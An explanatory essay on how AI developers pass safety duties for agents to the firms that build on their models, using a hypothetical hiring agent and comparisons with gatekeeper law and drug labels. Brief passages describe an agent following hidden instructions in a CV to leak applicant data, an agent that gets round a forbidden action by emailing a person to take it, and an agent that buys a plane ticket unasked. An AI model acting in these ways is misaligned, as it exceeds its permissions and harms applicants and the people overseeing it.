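# Precedents for delegating AI agent safety through platform and supplier terms

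## How an AI developer passes safety duties to the firms that build on its models

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their own products, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and also sell access to the underlying models through an API, an interface that lets another company's software send text to a model and get text back. Other firms use this access to build products, some of which are agents, programs that act through tools, for example by sending email or changing records. Because the developer makes the model but not the agent, it passes safety duties to these firms by contract. Anyone who buys access accepts a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and required safeguards, and takes responsibility for what the agent does.

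The AI developer is the supplier, the firm that makes the agent is the builder, and whoever uses the agent is the end user. In a hypothetical example, Pellworth, a company of six people, sells employers a hiring agent that uses the developer's model through an API. The agent reads CVs, ranks them against the job advert and questions applicants in a chat window. It can also move a candidate to the interview stage or send a rejection. A supermarket chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs.

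| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier (the AI developer) | Text going into the model and coming out, if it keeps and checks that text | The model, the filters around it, and whether Pellworth has access at all |
| Builder (Pellworth) | Its own instructions, the agent's logs, what customers do inside the product | Instructions, tools, permissions, the screens recruiters use, the choice of supplier |
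| End user (the supermarket chain) | Rankings, and whatever explanation Pellworth displays | Job criteria, who reviews the rankings and for how long |
| Applicant | The chat window and the result | Their own answers |

The supplier can see the CVs that go into the model and the ranking that comes out. It may also see the model's request to send 300 rejections, since an agent's tool requests are part of the model's output. But it cannot see whether a recruiter looked at the ranking in between, because that happens in Pellworth's or the chain's software.

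### What the two policies require

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic applies it to developers on its API, customers who come through a cloud provider, and end users of products that contain its models, so Pellworth and the supermarket chain both count as "users". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Both companies make exceptions for some government customers, but a firm like Pellworth gets the standard text.

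Each company first lists uses that it bans for everyone. Most of these bans, such as those on weapons, malware, fraud and child sexual abuse material, will rarely affect a hiring agent, but a few do. Anthropic forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, gender or disability. It also forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so Pellworth could not add a feature that grades applicants on how nervous they look on video. OpenAI has a similar ban for workplaces, and it also bans evaluating people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". It is unclear how far this second ban goes, because most recruiters look for personal traits such as conscientiousness.

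Anthropic's most important rule for Pellworth requires human review in eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. The employment entry covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", which fairly describes Pellworth's whole product. A qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. Anthropic waives the review for certain wholly favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring, so the agent may not advance or reject a candidate on its own. Anthropic also exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. Pellworth could therefore let the agent reject every applicant who has no forklift licence,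 but not every applicant it expects to drive a forklift badly.

OpenAI's shorter rule bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. These actions include any decision or step that materially affects a person's rights or "other consequential interests". The rule does not define who the reviewer should be, so a reviewer with no hiring experience might satisfy OpenAI's wording but would fail Anthropic's.

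These requirements change, so a builder who read the terms only in 2025 could now have them wrong. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied the high-risk rules only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses, so they probably would not have covered a ranking that only a recruiter sees. The current policy has no such limit. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the requirements for high-stakes uses among the points OpenAI had just clarified.

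Neither company specifies which firm must provide the reviewer. Pellworth can build a screen that holds every rejection until a recruiter confirms it, but only the supermarket chain can assign a competent person to review the rejections and give her enough time to do it.

The disclosure rules are simpler. Under Anthropic's policy, applicants must be told that AI helped produce the decision about them. A consumer-facing agent that talks to outside users must also make clear that it is AI, either at the start of each chat or in the interface. Pellworth does not have to name Claude. OpenAI's usage policies contain no express disclosure duty of this kind. They ban deceit and impersonation, which would stop Pellworth from presenting the agent as a human recruiter, but they do not clearly require Pellworth to disclose that the agent is AI.

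Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, "including actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". If a CV contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them by sending the applicant list to a stranger, Pellworth is responsible. OpenAI's terms have a similar effect. The section on responsibility for agents' actions in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) covers OpenAI's own agent features. For agents on the API, the services agreement holds the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application. That clause is from the May 2025 text. ConductAtlas dates the current version to 1 January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) kept the sentence unchanged in a version for US government buyers.

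Anthropic may respond to violations by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating access. OpenAI can withdraw access or impose other penalties, and it offers an appeal. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also require the builder to defend Anthropic, and pay any judgment, when a third party brings a claim over the builder's data or over a use that violates the policy. The general liability cap of twelve months' fees does not apply to that duty. OpenAI's 2025 agreement imposes a broader duty, which covers any third-party claim related to the customer's application, even if nobody broke a rule. If a rejected warehouse applicant sued OpenAI, Pellworth would probably have to pay OpenAI's legal costs.

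### Flow-down clauses and the cloud

Pellworth has agreed to all these terms, but the supermarket chain has not. The chain's contract is with Pellworth, and a contract generally binds only the parties to it. A supplier can address this with a flow-down clause, which obliges its customers to impose the supplier's rules on their own customers. OpenAI's terms include such a clause for Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices. The customer must disclose that the speech comes from AI and must require its end users to follow the same rules. If Pellworth used that feature for telephone interviews, it would have to write OpenAI's rules into its own contract with the chain.

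The two companies use looser wording for their general policies. OpenAI's customers promise that they "will not permit End Users to" break its policies, which lets them choose how to prevent it. Anthropic allows the customer and its users to use the services only in compliance with its policy. In its earlier terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required only "reasonable efforts" to make end users comply, so a builder that tried and failed had kept that promise. Under the current terms, Anthropic may suspend Pellworth if one employer gets around the review step, even if Pellworth worked hard to prevent it. The employer may learn of the rule only if Pellworth passes it on.

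Pellworth would still have these duties if it bought the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Under the May 2026 version of AWS's service terms, anyone who uses a third-party model accepts that model's own terms. AWS collects those terms on a page called *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, under which Anthropic remains the seller of its models and its usage policy still applies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require Pellworth to follow the cloud provider's policies. Pellworth must also submit a one-time usage form before it first uses a Claude model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

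Anthropic writes the rule about reviewing applicants, but AWS does the monitoring and holds any evidence of a breach. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and of the model developers' terms. It keeps traffic for up to 30 days, retaining what its classifiers flag for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5. It does not share this traffic with the developer, but it may give the developer information about a customer's usage that excludes the content. If a check finds a possible breach, AWS may email the customer with questions, and it may suspend access if the customer has broken the terms or does not reply.

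This division of labour is recent for the newest models. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that builders had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, for possible human review, to use that model. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now does the reviewing itself and Anthropic receives no content. With an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing for review. If builders choose a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, their content does go to Anthropic.

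### Policy, guidance and safeguard

Suppliers also give builders integration guidance, which is separate from policy and carries no penalty of its own. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is a help page of examples, such as not using agents to manipulate online polls, and Anthropic said when it published the page that it does not replace the policy. Pellworth could ignore the page and still comply if it followed the policy itself. However, OpenAI's service terms require API customers to follow its documentation when using the API, and to ensure that their end users do too, which makes at least some technical advice a contractual duty.

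A technical safeguard is a block that the builder cannot switch off. Anthropic runs filters that stop certain outputs in real time. It may adjust them for approved customers, and it notes that hitting a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Bedrock's review setting is an even clearer example. Unless Pellworth permits review by AWS or has obtained an exemption, its requests to Claude Fable 5 fail with an error message, without anyone having to notice a breach or decide on a punishment.

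The supplier cannot enforce the rule about reviewing applicants this way, because a filter on its side cannot distinguish a recruiter who reads forty CVs from one who clicks "approve all". Pellworth could build its own block into the product, but it could also remove it. The supplier therefore has to rely on a written term, and the threat of enforcing it, for the duty that matters most here.

### When the threat is enough

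A simple condition from the economics of law enforcement gives a first idea of how much that threat is worth. A term deters a violation when

**p × L > g**

Here p is the chance that the supplier catches and punishes the violation, and g is the gain from violating. The cut-off loss, L, is the money a violator loses when access ends, plus the cost and delay of finding a replacement.

Suppose that dropping human review would bring Pellworth $40,000 in extra sales, because employers like a product that takes up none of their recruiters' time. If it lost access to the model, it would forfeit $5,000 in prepaid credit and spend $15,000 on moving to another one. Its loss, L, is then $20,000, so the term fails to deter it even if the supplier catches every violation. If Pellworth had instead tuned its whole product to one model, so that L came to $400,000, any p above one in ten would be enough to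 deter it. Contract terms can also change L. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment falls due at once when OpenAI terminates, which raises L for a large customer but not for a small one that pays as it goes. An indemnity claim would come on top of L, but only if somebody sued.

The condition describes a person who knows the rule and weighs up breaking it, but many violations happen without that calculation. The chain's recruiters may never have heard of Anthropic's policy, so p and L would not affect their thinking. Or they may know the rule, begin by reading every CV, and stop after seeing a few hundred sensible rankings, without ever deciding to. Professional norms can also lead a recruiter to comply even when p is zero, because she thinks reading the rejected CVs is her job.

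Long before AI developers did, other industries set rules for parties they do not employ, and four of them offer evidence of how well such rules work. A US drug maker prints safety warnings on a drug's label, with the most serious in a boxed warning, but doctors are generally free to prescribe against the label. Because the maker ordinarily cannot cut a doctor off, labels are close to a test of what a written warning does by itself.

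Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for merchants through acquirers, the banks that give merchants access to a network and are responsible to the network for them. A merchant that can no longer take cards may lose much of its business, so L is large.

Apple and Google review apps before allowing them into their stores, and OpenAI once did the same with applications built on its models. Reviewing apps first lets a company reject a harmful one instead of having to catch it later.

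Cloud providers rent out computing under acceptable use policies. AWS (2026) holds its customers responsible for their end users and requires them to suspend any end user they know is breaking the rules. AWS also promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or obey the law, so it has to enforce its rules on activity it mostly does not look at.

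## Four views of what supplier terms can do

People who agree that Pellworth's agent needs a human reviewer can still disagree about what Anthropic's terms should do. Some want the builder to be responsible for the review, because it knows the product and its users best. Others want the supplier to police builders, because it can cut off their access. Sceptics think the terms mostly settle who gets the blame after something goes wrong. Civil-liberties critics worry that the terms do work, and let a private company forbid things the law allows. Some of these views are compatible, since one can want Pellworth to be responsible for the review and Anthropic to check that it happens.

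### The builder should carry the duty

In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues assign much of the work of keeping an agent safe to the builder, which they call the system deployer. The builder controls the agent's instructions and tools, and often knows more about the field than the model's developer or even the user. They therefore want the builder or the user to test whether the agent suits its task, in conditions as close as possible to real use.

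Whoever runs such tests must know how the parts of the agent fit together, because small errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose Pellworth's agent takes twenty steps to process each applicant and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 18% of applicants will be affected by at least one error. Anthropic can measure how well its model reads a CV, but Pellworth decides how many steps there are and which one sends the rejection. Shavit and colleagues describe an early builder that split the work of an AWS troubleshooting agent into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. They suggest that builders who cannot test everything start with risky actions such as payments.

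The builder also designs the review step. People who must approve many actions quickly cannot think about each one, and Shavit and colleagues ask whether minimum review times would help. Pellworth could make its screen show a CV for thirty seconds before the "reject" button works, a delay that Anthropic has no way to add.

The developer cannot guarantee how its model will behave. Shavit and colleagues therefore favor relying more on safeguards around the model, such as human approval for high-stakes actions, and the builder controls most of those safeguards. This only partly supports making Pellworth responsible, because a company of six people is unlikely to predict the model's behavior better than Anthropic can.

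Even supporters of this view usually expect something from the supplier in return. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, says downstream developers have "a crucial role in anticipating deployment-specific risks". It also asks model providers to give those developers the documentation they need for this. OpenAI calls responsible use "a shared priority" and offers builders moderation tools, but warns that its rules do not replace their legal and professional duties.

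The cloud industry has divided duties along these lines for much longer. Under AWS's Shared Responsibility Model, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product, because each party is responsible for what it can change. A customer that rents a virtual server has to update the operating system, set up the firewall and decide who can log in. If the customer buys a managed storage service instead, AWS takes over the operating system, and the customer manages its data and the permissions to read it.

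For Pellworth, this would make Anthropic responsible for the model and its filters, Pellworth for the tools and permissions, and the supermarket chain for the recruiters. But responsibility for faults is harder to assign than in cloud security, where an investigator can usually work out who should have updated the server that let an intruder in. If the agent marks down applicants with career gaps, the cause may be the model's training, Pellworth's instructions, the chain's job criteria or some mixture.

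Shavit and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and they say their division of roles should not settle who is responsible. In their example of an agent that diagnoses illness, more responsibility may fall on the doctor if a hospital uses it, and more on the builder if consumers use it as an app. By the same reasoning, Pellworth might bear more responsibility when its customer is a corner shop that has never hired anyone than when it is a supermarket chain with a personnel department.

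### The supplier should act as gatekeeper

Pellworth may know its product best but still have a reason to drop the review step if a rival sells a cheaper agent without one. Shavit and colleagues see the same problem with monitoring, which builders in competitive markets may reduce to undercut each other's prices. People who favour gatekeeping therefore look for someone else who can stop the violation.

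The idea comes from corporate law. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who could have prevented misconduct by refusing to cooperate, even though they neither committed it nor benefited most from it. Accountants and lawyers are the standard examples. If an accountant refuses to approve false accounts, the client may be unable to use them to sell shares.

Kraakman gave four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability, and Zittrain (2006) later used them to analyse internet companies in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The conditions are for a law that makes gatekeepers act, so they do not directly predict whether a supplier's own terms will work. They do identify what a supplier would need to be an effective gatekeeper.

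The misconduct must be serious, and the penalties the law can realistically impose on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. An employer that discriminates can already be sued, so a gatekeeper is needed only where lawsuits do too little to deter discrimination, which may be because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason or because the wrongdoer has no money. Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that someone who cannot pay for the harm they cause has too little reason to take care. If Pellworth owns $200,000 and its agent does $10 million of damage, Pellworth cannot be made to pay the other $9.8 million. For the same reason, its promise to cover Anthropic's legal costs is worth at most $200,000.

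For a legal duty to be useful, the gatekeeper must also lack enough reason to act without one. If fear of scandal already led Anthropic to police its builders thoroughly, the duty would add only paperwork. Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but it also earns fees from every builder it keeps.

The third condition is probably the hardest for AI developers to meet. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". An accountant's refusal matters little if another accountant will approve the same accounts. Pellworth may be able to switch to another developer's model, or download one with public weights and run it on its own machines. Partnership on AI notes that, in the latter case, the original developer cannot shut down what others have built.

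Finally, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. That cost depends on the rule being enforced. A supplier can scan the text passing through its model for malware fairly cheaply, but to find out whether recruiters read the CVs, it would have to audit Pellworth and perhaps the chain as well. In the deterrence condition p × L > g, cheap detection raises p, and a lack of alternatives raises L.

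Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent parties, which grows quickly when violations are rare. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 builders, 100 of whom seriously break its rules. If its checks catch 90% of the violators and wrongly flag 2% of everyone else, it will flag 90 guilty builders and 1,998 innocent ones. It can then suspend them all, or pay people to investigate about 22 innocent builders for every guilty one.

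How much a gatekeeper has to know depends on its role. In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches over a client in a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. Anthropic and OpenAI already do some whistleblowing by reporting child sexual abuse material they detect. The rule about reviewing applicants requires a chaperone. An accountant can fill that role for a few dozen clients whose business she knows well, but it would be much harder for a developer with a very large number of API customers.

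The legal scholar Andrew Tuch is more doubtful about the whole approach. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), he argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the existing liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. This depends on many conditions that are hard to establish, especially when lawmakers add a new duty to existing ones.

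#### Firms as enforcers

A well-known weakness of accountants as gatekeepers is that the client pays them and can take its business elsewhere. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, studied companies with more leverage. US regulators have required large firms in technology, banking, oil and pharmaceuticals to police the businesses they deal with. For instance, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to put privacy protections into its contracts with service providers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required BP to audit the operators of offshore platforms. Such an "enforcer-firm" is usually a customer or a vital partner of the business it polices, so its threat to end the relationship can be devastating.

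Van Loo thinks these firms have other advantages over a public regulator. They learn a lot about their partners through ordinary business, and they often have more staff. In 2016, Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance, while the federal consumer-finance regulator had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks.

He does not endorse the model, because nobody has properly tested it. One study found that more frequent EPA inspections cut factory pollution by about 3%, but he knew of no similar evidence for enforcer-firms. He also expects an enforcer-firm's threat to end the relationship to be weaker when the business it polices has many other partners. And when several firms share the monitoring, each may assume that another is doing it. For example, Pellworth, AWS and Anthropic could each assume that another is watching the recruiters if the AI model is bought through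 AWS.

An AI developer only partly fits Van Loo's description. Pellworth is Anthropic's customer and can leave, much as a company can leave its auditor. But Pellworth also depends on Anthropic for a component it cannot make, which gives Anthropic some of an enforcer-firm's power. The extent of that power depends mainly on how hard the model is to replace.

Competition may also make builders secretive. Van Loo warns that firms may hide information from an enforcer that could become a rival, and he mentions Amazon's reputation for hiring outside businesses, studying their work and then taking it in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own agents, so Pellworth has a commercial reason to keep its logs private even if it follows every rule.

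#### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their customers are before doing business with them, a practice called know-your-customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes a version for cloud companies, which would identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models and report high-risk cases to the government. The scheme would not cover Pellworth, because it trains no such models.

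AI developers have nevertheless begun to run such checks on some API customers. Anthropic runs verified access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for looser safeguards. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. A product that only uses a model for its own features, like Pellworth's, does not need approval.

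Identity checks mainly help against displacement, because they make it harder for a barred builder to return under a new name. The supplier learns who Pellworth is, but very little about how Pellworth's customers treat applicants. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents could also carry identifiers, like business registrations, that lead back to whoever is responsible for them. A bank could then refuse to deal with an agent without one. Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many settings, to limit surveillance, and they expect criminals to forge them.

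### Terms mainly move blame

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes AI products as the joint work of several firms connected by flows of data. No single firm controls the result, and each can see only part of the chain, up to its "accountability horizon". Pellworth, for example, cannot see how Anthropic trained the model, and Anthropic cannot see the recruiter. A contract can make Pellworth responsible for both without letting it see more of the chain.

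Shavit and colleagues cite this work and add an example in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made a more reliable model, the builder could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each of them can blame the others, and the one who is held responsible may not have been able to prevent the mistake.

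Suppliers write the contracts, so they have the first say in who is responsible. Lilian Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, examined the terms of a sample of generative AI companies in early 2023. They found that the companies tried to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their models generate the content. The study focused on copyright and data protection and is now nearly four years old. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, which moves some risk back to the supplier, but neither has made a comparable promise for claims by rejected job applicants.

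Blame can also pass down to the recruiter. She would then be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If Pellworth sends a recruiter 300 rankings an hour and she approves them all, every decision will be recorded as made by a qualified human.

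#### Reasons not to look

A supplier that is liable for the misconduct it finds may prefer not to monitor for it. Kraakman reports the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that when a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing, monitoring helps it prevent misconduct but also produces evidence against it when misconduct happens anyway. If the second effect is larger, the company will monitor too little or not at all.

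Courts can strengthen this effect by treating supervision as a sign of control. Van Loo notes that courts deciding whether a company is liable for its telemarketers have counted monitoring the calls or editing the script as control. An AI developer that inspected Pellworth's review screen and asked for changes might therefore be more likely to share Pellworth's liability than one that published a strict rule and never checked compliance.

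Something similar happened to early online services. In a 1991 case that Zittrain recounts, a court treated CompuServe as a distributor of a defamatory newsletter because the court wrongly believed that CompuServe could not screen uploads. Four years later, another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy screened its users' messages. The second court accepted that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode that ruling in 1996, partly to remove the incentive to screen less.

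One way lawmakers can avoid the problem is to make a supplier liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor. Kraakman regards this as a natural solution but warns that a company would then no longer bear the full cost of the harm its business causes. Under such a rule, Anthropic would owe nothing if it sampled its traffic, followed up on complaints and still missed a violation.

#### Compliance on paper

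Supervision can also be just for show. In one FTC lawsuit that Van Loo describes, a company sent a telemarketer written reprimands for misconduct. Its representative then reassured the telemarketer that they were meant to make sure "nobody can say that I never told them lol". The reprimands could have protected the company in court without changing the phone calls.

Most empty compliance is less cynical than this. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that American employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures that looked like compliance, and that judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance even where they did little for employees. Pellworth's approval screen could become such a procedure without anyone intending it.

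#### What can be said for the terms

Defenders of contract terms answer that businesses consult their contracts to find out what they owe each other, so a clause can guide conduct even if no one expects to sue over it, as Van Loo points out. Facebook's lawyers, for example, reviewed any contract that departed from the company's approved privacy template. Anthropic's rule would do more than assign blame if it led Pellworth to build a review screen that it would otherwise have skipped.

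Shifting the cost of a harm can alone change behaviour if whoever bears the cost can both pay it and prevent the harm. Under the standard economic analysis in Kraakman's survey, whom the law makes liable matters little if both parties can pay and bargain easily, because they will reallocate the cost by agreement. Pellworth probably cannot pay a large judgment, and it accepted Anthropic's standard terms without bargaining. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for small builders. A bank that builds its own agent has more to lose and more room to negotiate.

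The law can also prevent a contract from shifting responsibility. The US Food and Drug Administration holds drug companies responsible for what their contract manufacturers do. It also inspects the contractors and has told them that they are responsible for quality "regardless of agreements in place". Van Loo's *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* disputes the common belief that companies can escape liability for many kinds of harm by outsourcing the work.

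### Private suppliers should not decide which lawful uses are allowed

All the arguments so far depend on the supplier's rules being worth following. But the rules also prohibit conduct that is legal in many places. Anthropic bans erotic chats, and OpenAI bans political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling. A builder who writes software for a lawful casino or a mayoral candidate loses access to a leading model for that purpose, despite breaking no law.

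Civil-liberties groups developed this objection against payment companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, has argued for more than a decade that banks and card networks should not cut people off over lawful speech. A few companies control a service that almost every publisher needs. They are unelected, and they may close a customer's account without giving a reason or a hearing. They also have little incentive to be lenient. If a builder of adult fiction pays a supplier $500 a month and a scandal over one story could cost the supplier millions, its easiest policy is to ban the whole category. Critics say payment companies have put the same pressure on lawful adult content.

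Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticizes Kraakman for focusing on how to stop misconduct by the people a gatekeeper controls and leaving out those people's own rights, such as free expression and privacy. She argues that the more a gatekeeper controls participation in democratic life, the more responsibility it should have for human rights. On that test, OpenAI would need a better justification for its ban on political campaigning than for its ban on gambling.

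Van Loo's enforcer-firms raise a similar difficulty. US law generally requires a public agency to consult the public when it writes a rule and to disclose its records on request. Van Loo notes that those laws do not apply to a private company that writes a rule into a contract, even on a regulator's orders. If Anthropic changes its definition of a qualified reviewer, builders have to accept the change or leave.

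The supplier may also have interests of its own. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021), the legal scholar Thomas Kadri starts from the old advice against letting a fox guard a henhouse, and he wants to strip online platforms of their "unbounded" power over important questions of internet policy. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its models' output to train substitutes for those models. Its reason is that the new model could gain the old one's abilities without its safeguards, which is plausible, but the rule also protects OpenAI from competitors. A builder has no neutral body to ask which purpose explains a particular decision.

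Governments can object to supplier terms on their own behalf, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic when it refused to accept any restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude. On this reasoning, elected officials and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a contractor that can veto a lawful operation has taken over part of their job.

Both developers allow some exceptions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national-security uses before allowing them, and can exempt particular partners from some of its other rules. The supplier decides in every case, but large and official customers have a way to argue for exceptions. The builder of adult fiction probably has less chance of being heard.

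People who favour gatekeeping reply that a use can be dangerous for years before lawmakers ban it, and that a company that sees the danger sooner should not have to assist with it. They can add that Pellworth is free to buy from someone else, but this weakens their own position. A supplier's ban takes little freedom from builders who can easily switch suppliers, but it also prevents little harm. The ban is effective only when switching is hard, and then the supplier has the power that its critics object to.

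### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about values, since no experiment can show who should decide what a lawful business may do. But much of it is about six questions that evidence from other industries can help answer.

1. Do words alone change conduct? Those who would leave the duty with builders need many of them to follow a rule because they have read it and think it reasonable. Sceptics expect people to carry on as before and keep a copy of the rule for their lawyers.

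2. Does losing access hurt enough? Gatekeeping depends on violators having nowhere comparable to go. The civil-liberties objection depends on this too, because a ban that people can easily avoid is not much of a restriction.

3. Does review before release work? If a supplier could examine an agent before anyone used it, it would not have to catch the builder later. But an agent can change after approval whenever the builder edits its instructions, and a reviewer may miss what happens only in real use.

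4. Can the supplier see violations? Even a determined enforcer can miss them. Van Loo describes call-centre workers for Citibank who worked out which calls the bank would check, and departed from the script only on the others.

5. Must law stand behind the terms? Regulators ordered Van Loo's enforcer-firms to act and could punish them for failing. If suppliers police builders well only under such orders, voluntary terms will disappoint. If they do it well without orders, the law may have more to do in limiting their power than in adding to it.

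6. Do AI agents differ in kind from the products that earlier suppliers tried to control? A merchant or a doctor decides to break a rule, while an agent may break one that its builder meant to follow. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that may not take a certain action itself, but may send email, and so persuades a person to take the action for it.

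## Does a written warning change what professionals do? Evidence from drug labels

A US drug label is a long document that the maker drafts and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national drug regulator, approves. It sets out what the drug is for, the doses, the known risks and the patients who should not take it. Doctors can read the label, but unlike Pellworth they have never agreed to follow it.

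### Whom a label binds

A drug's label binds its maker, which may promote the drug only for the uses on the label and can be prosecuted for promoting others. A doctor may prescribe the same drug for another disease, at another dose or to a patient whom the label excludes. This off-label prescribing is generally legal, according to *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. Much of it is good medicine, because companies rarely test a drug on every kind of patient it might help.

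Doctors who ignore a warning run some risks. A state medical board can discipline them, an insurer can refuse to pay for the drug, and an injured patient's lawyer can show the label to a jury. But the maker usually cannot stop them from prescribing the drug, since it reaches patients through wholesalers and pharmacies.

The maker has its own reason to write warnings, because patients can sue it for failing to warn of a risk. In most states, courts apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor and does not have to warn the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risk against the benefit, and the patient cannot get the drug without the doctor's prescription. Some courts make exceptions where no doctor considers the individual case, as in mass vaccination. The doctrine would be hard to apply to most AI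 products, which have no licensed professional between the supplier and the end user.

The patient must usually also prove that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision. If the doctor testifies that she already knew of the risk, or that she never reads labels, the claim often fails. The maker can therefore meet its legal duty without changing how anyone prescribes. Sceptics expect a similar result from supplier terms.

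But a warning does not always protect the maker. In 2000, a physician assistant at a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her hand and forearm. Phenergan's label warned of this danger but did not rule out pushing the drug directly into a vein, which is riskier than a slow drip. Levine settled with the clinic and also sued Wyeth, and a jury set her damages at $7.4 million.

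In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the drug maker Wyeth could be liable under state law for a label that the FDA had approved. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, and the Court held that the maker remains responsible for its label at all times. Wyeth could have avoided liability only with clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court largely protected makers of generic drugs from such claims, because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label.

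Wyeth had to pay even though the physician assistant had also made mistakes, so a written warning did not shift all of the blame to the professional. But the ruling gives drug makers much more reason to add warnings than to find out whether doctors follow them. Adding a warning costs a company very little compared with the millions it can lose by omitting one. Labels may therefore grow so long that doctors stop reading them.

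### Warnings that asked for more care

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could fatally disturb the heart's rhythm in people who had certain diseases or took certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998, the FDA added these dangers to the boxed warning, and the maker sent a letter to health professionals. Researchers compared the year before with the year after at two managed-care organisations and in one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Before the change, 26%, 30% and 60% of cisapride users at the three sites had a disease or another prescription that should have ruled the drug out. Afterwards, the figures were 24%, 28% and 58%.

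The warning therefore spared about two patients in every 100 users. Even that estimate may be too high, because comparing only two years ignores any decline that had already begun. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a warning about a bladder drug, notes that studies with stronger designs tend to find smaller or more mixed effects. The maker ended ordinary US sales of cisapride in 2000.

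Doctors heed some warnings. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) presents a review of 49 studies, selected from 1,432 records and covering 16 drugs or drug classes. Dusetzina and her colleagues published the review in 2012. The results depended on what the FDA had asked doctors to do.

| Request to doctors | Usual result |
|---|---|
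| Monitor patients more closely, for instance with blood tests | No large or lasting increase, even after repeated advisories |
| Stop prescribing two drugs together | A gradual decline, mostly after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Stop prescribing to one group of patients | A decline in that group, and also in groups the warning did not cover |
| Use general caution | Anything from no change to a large fall |

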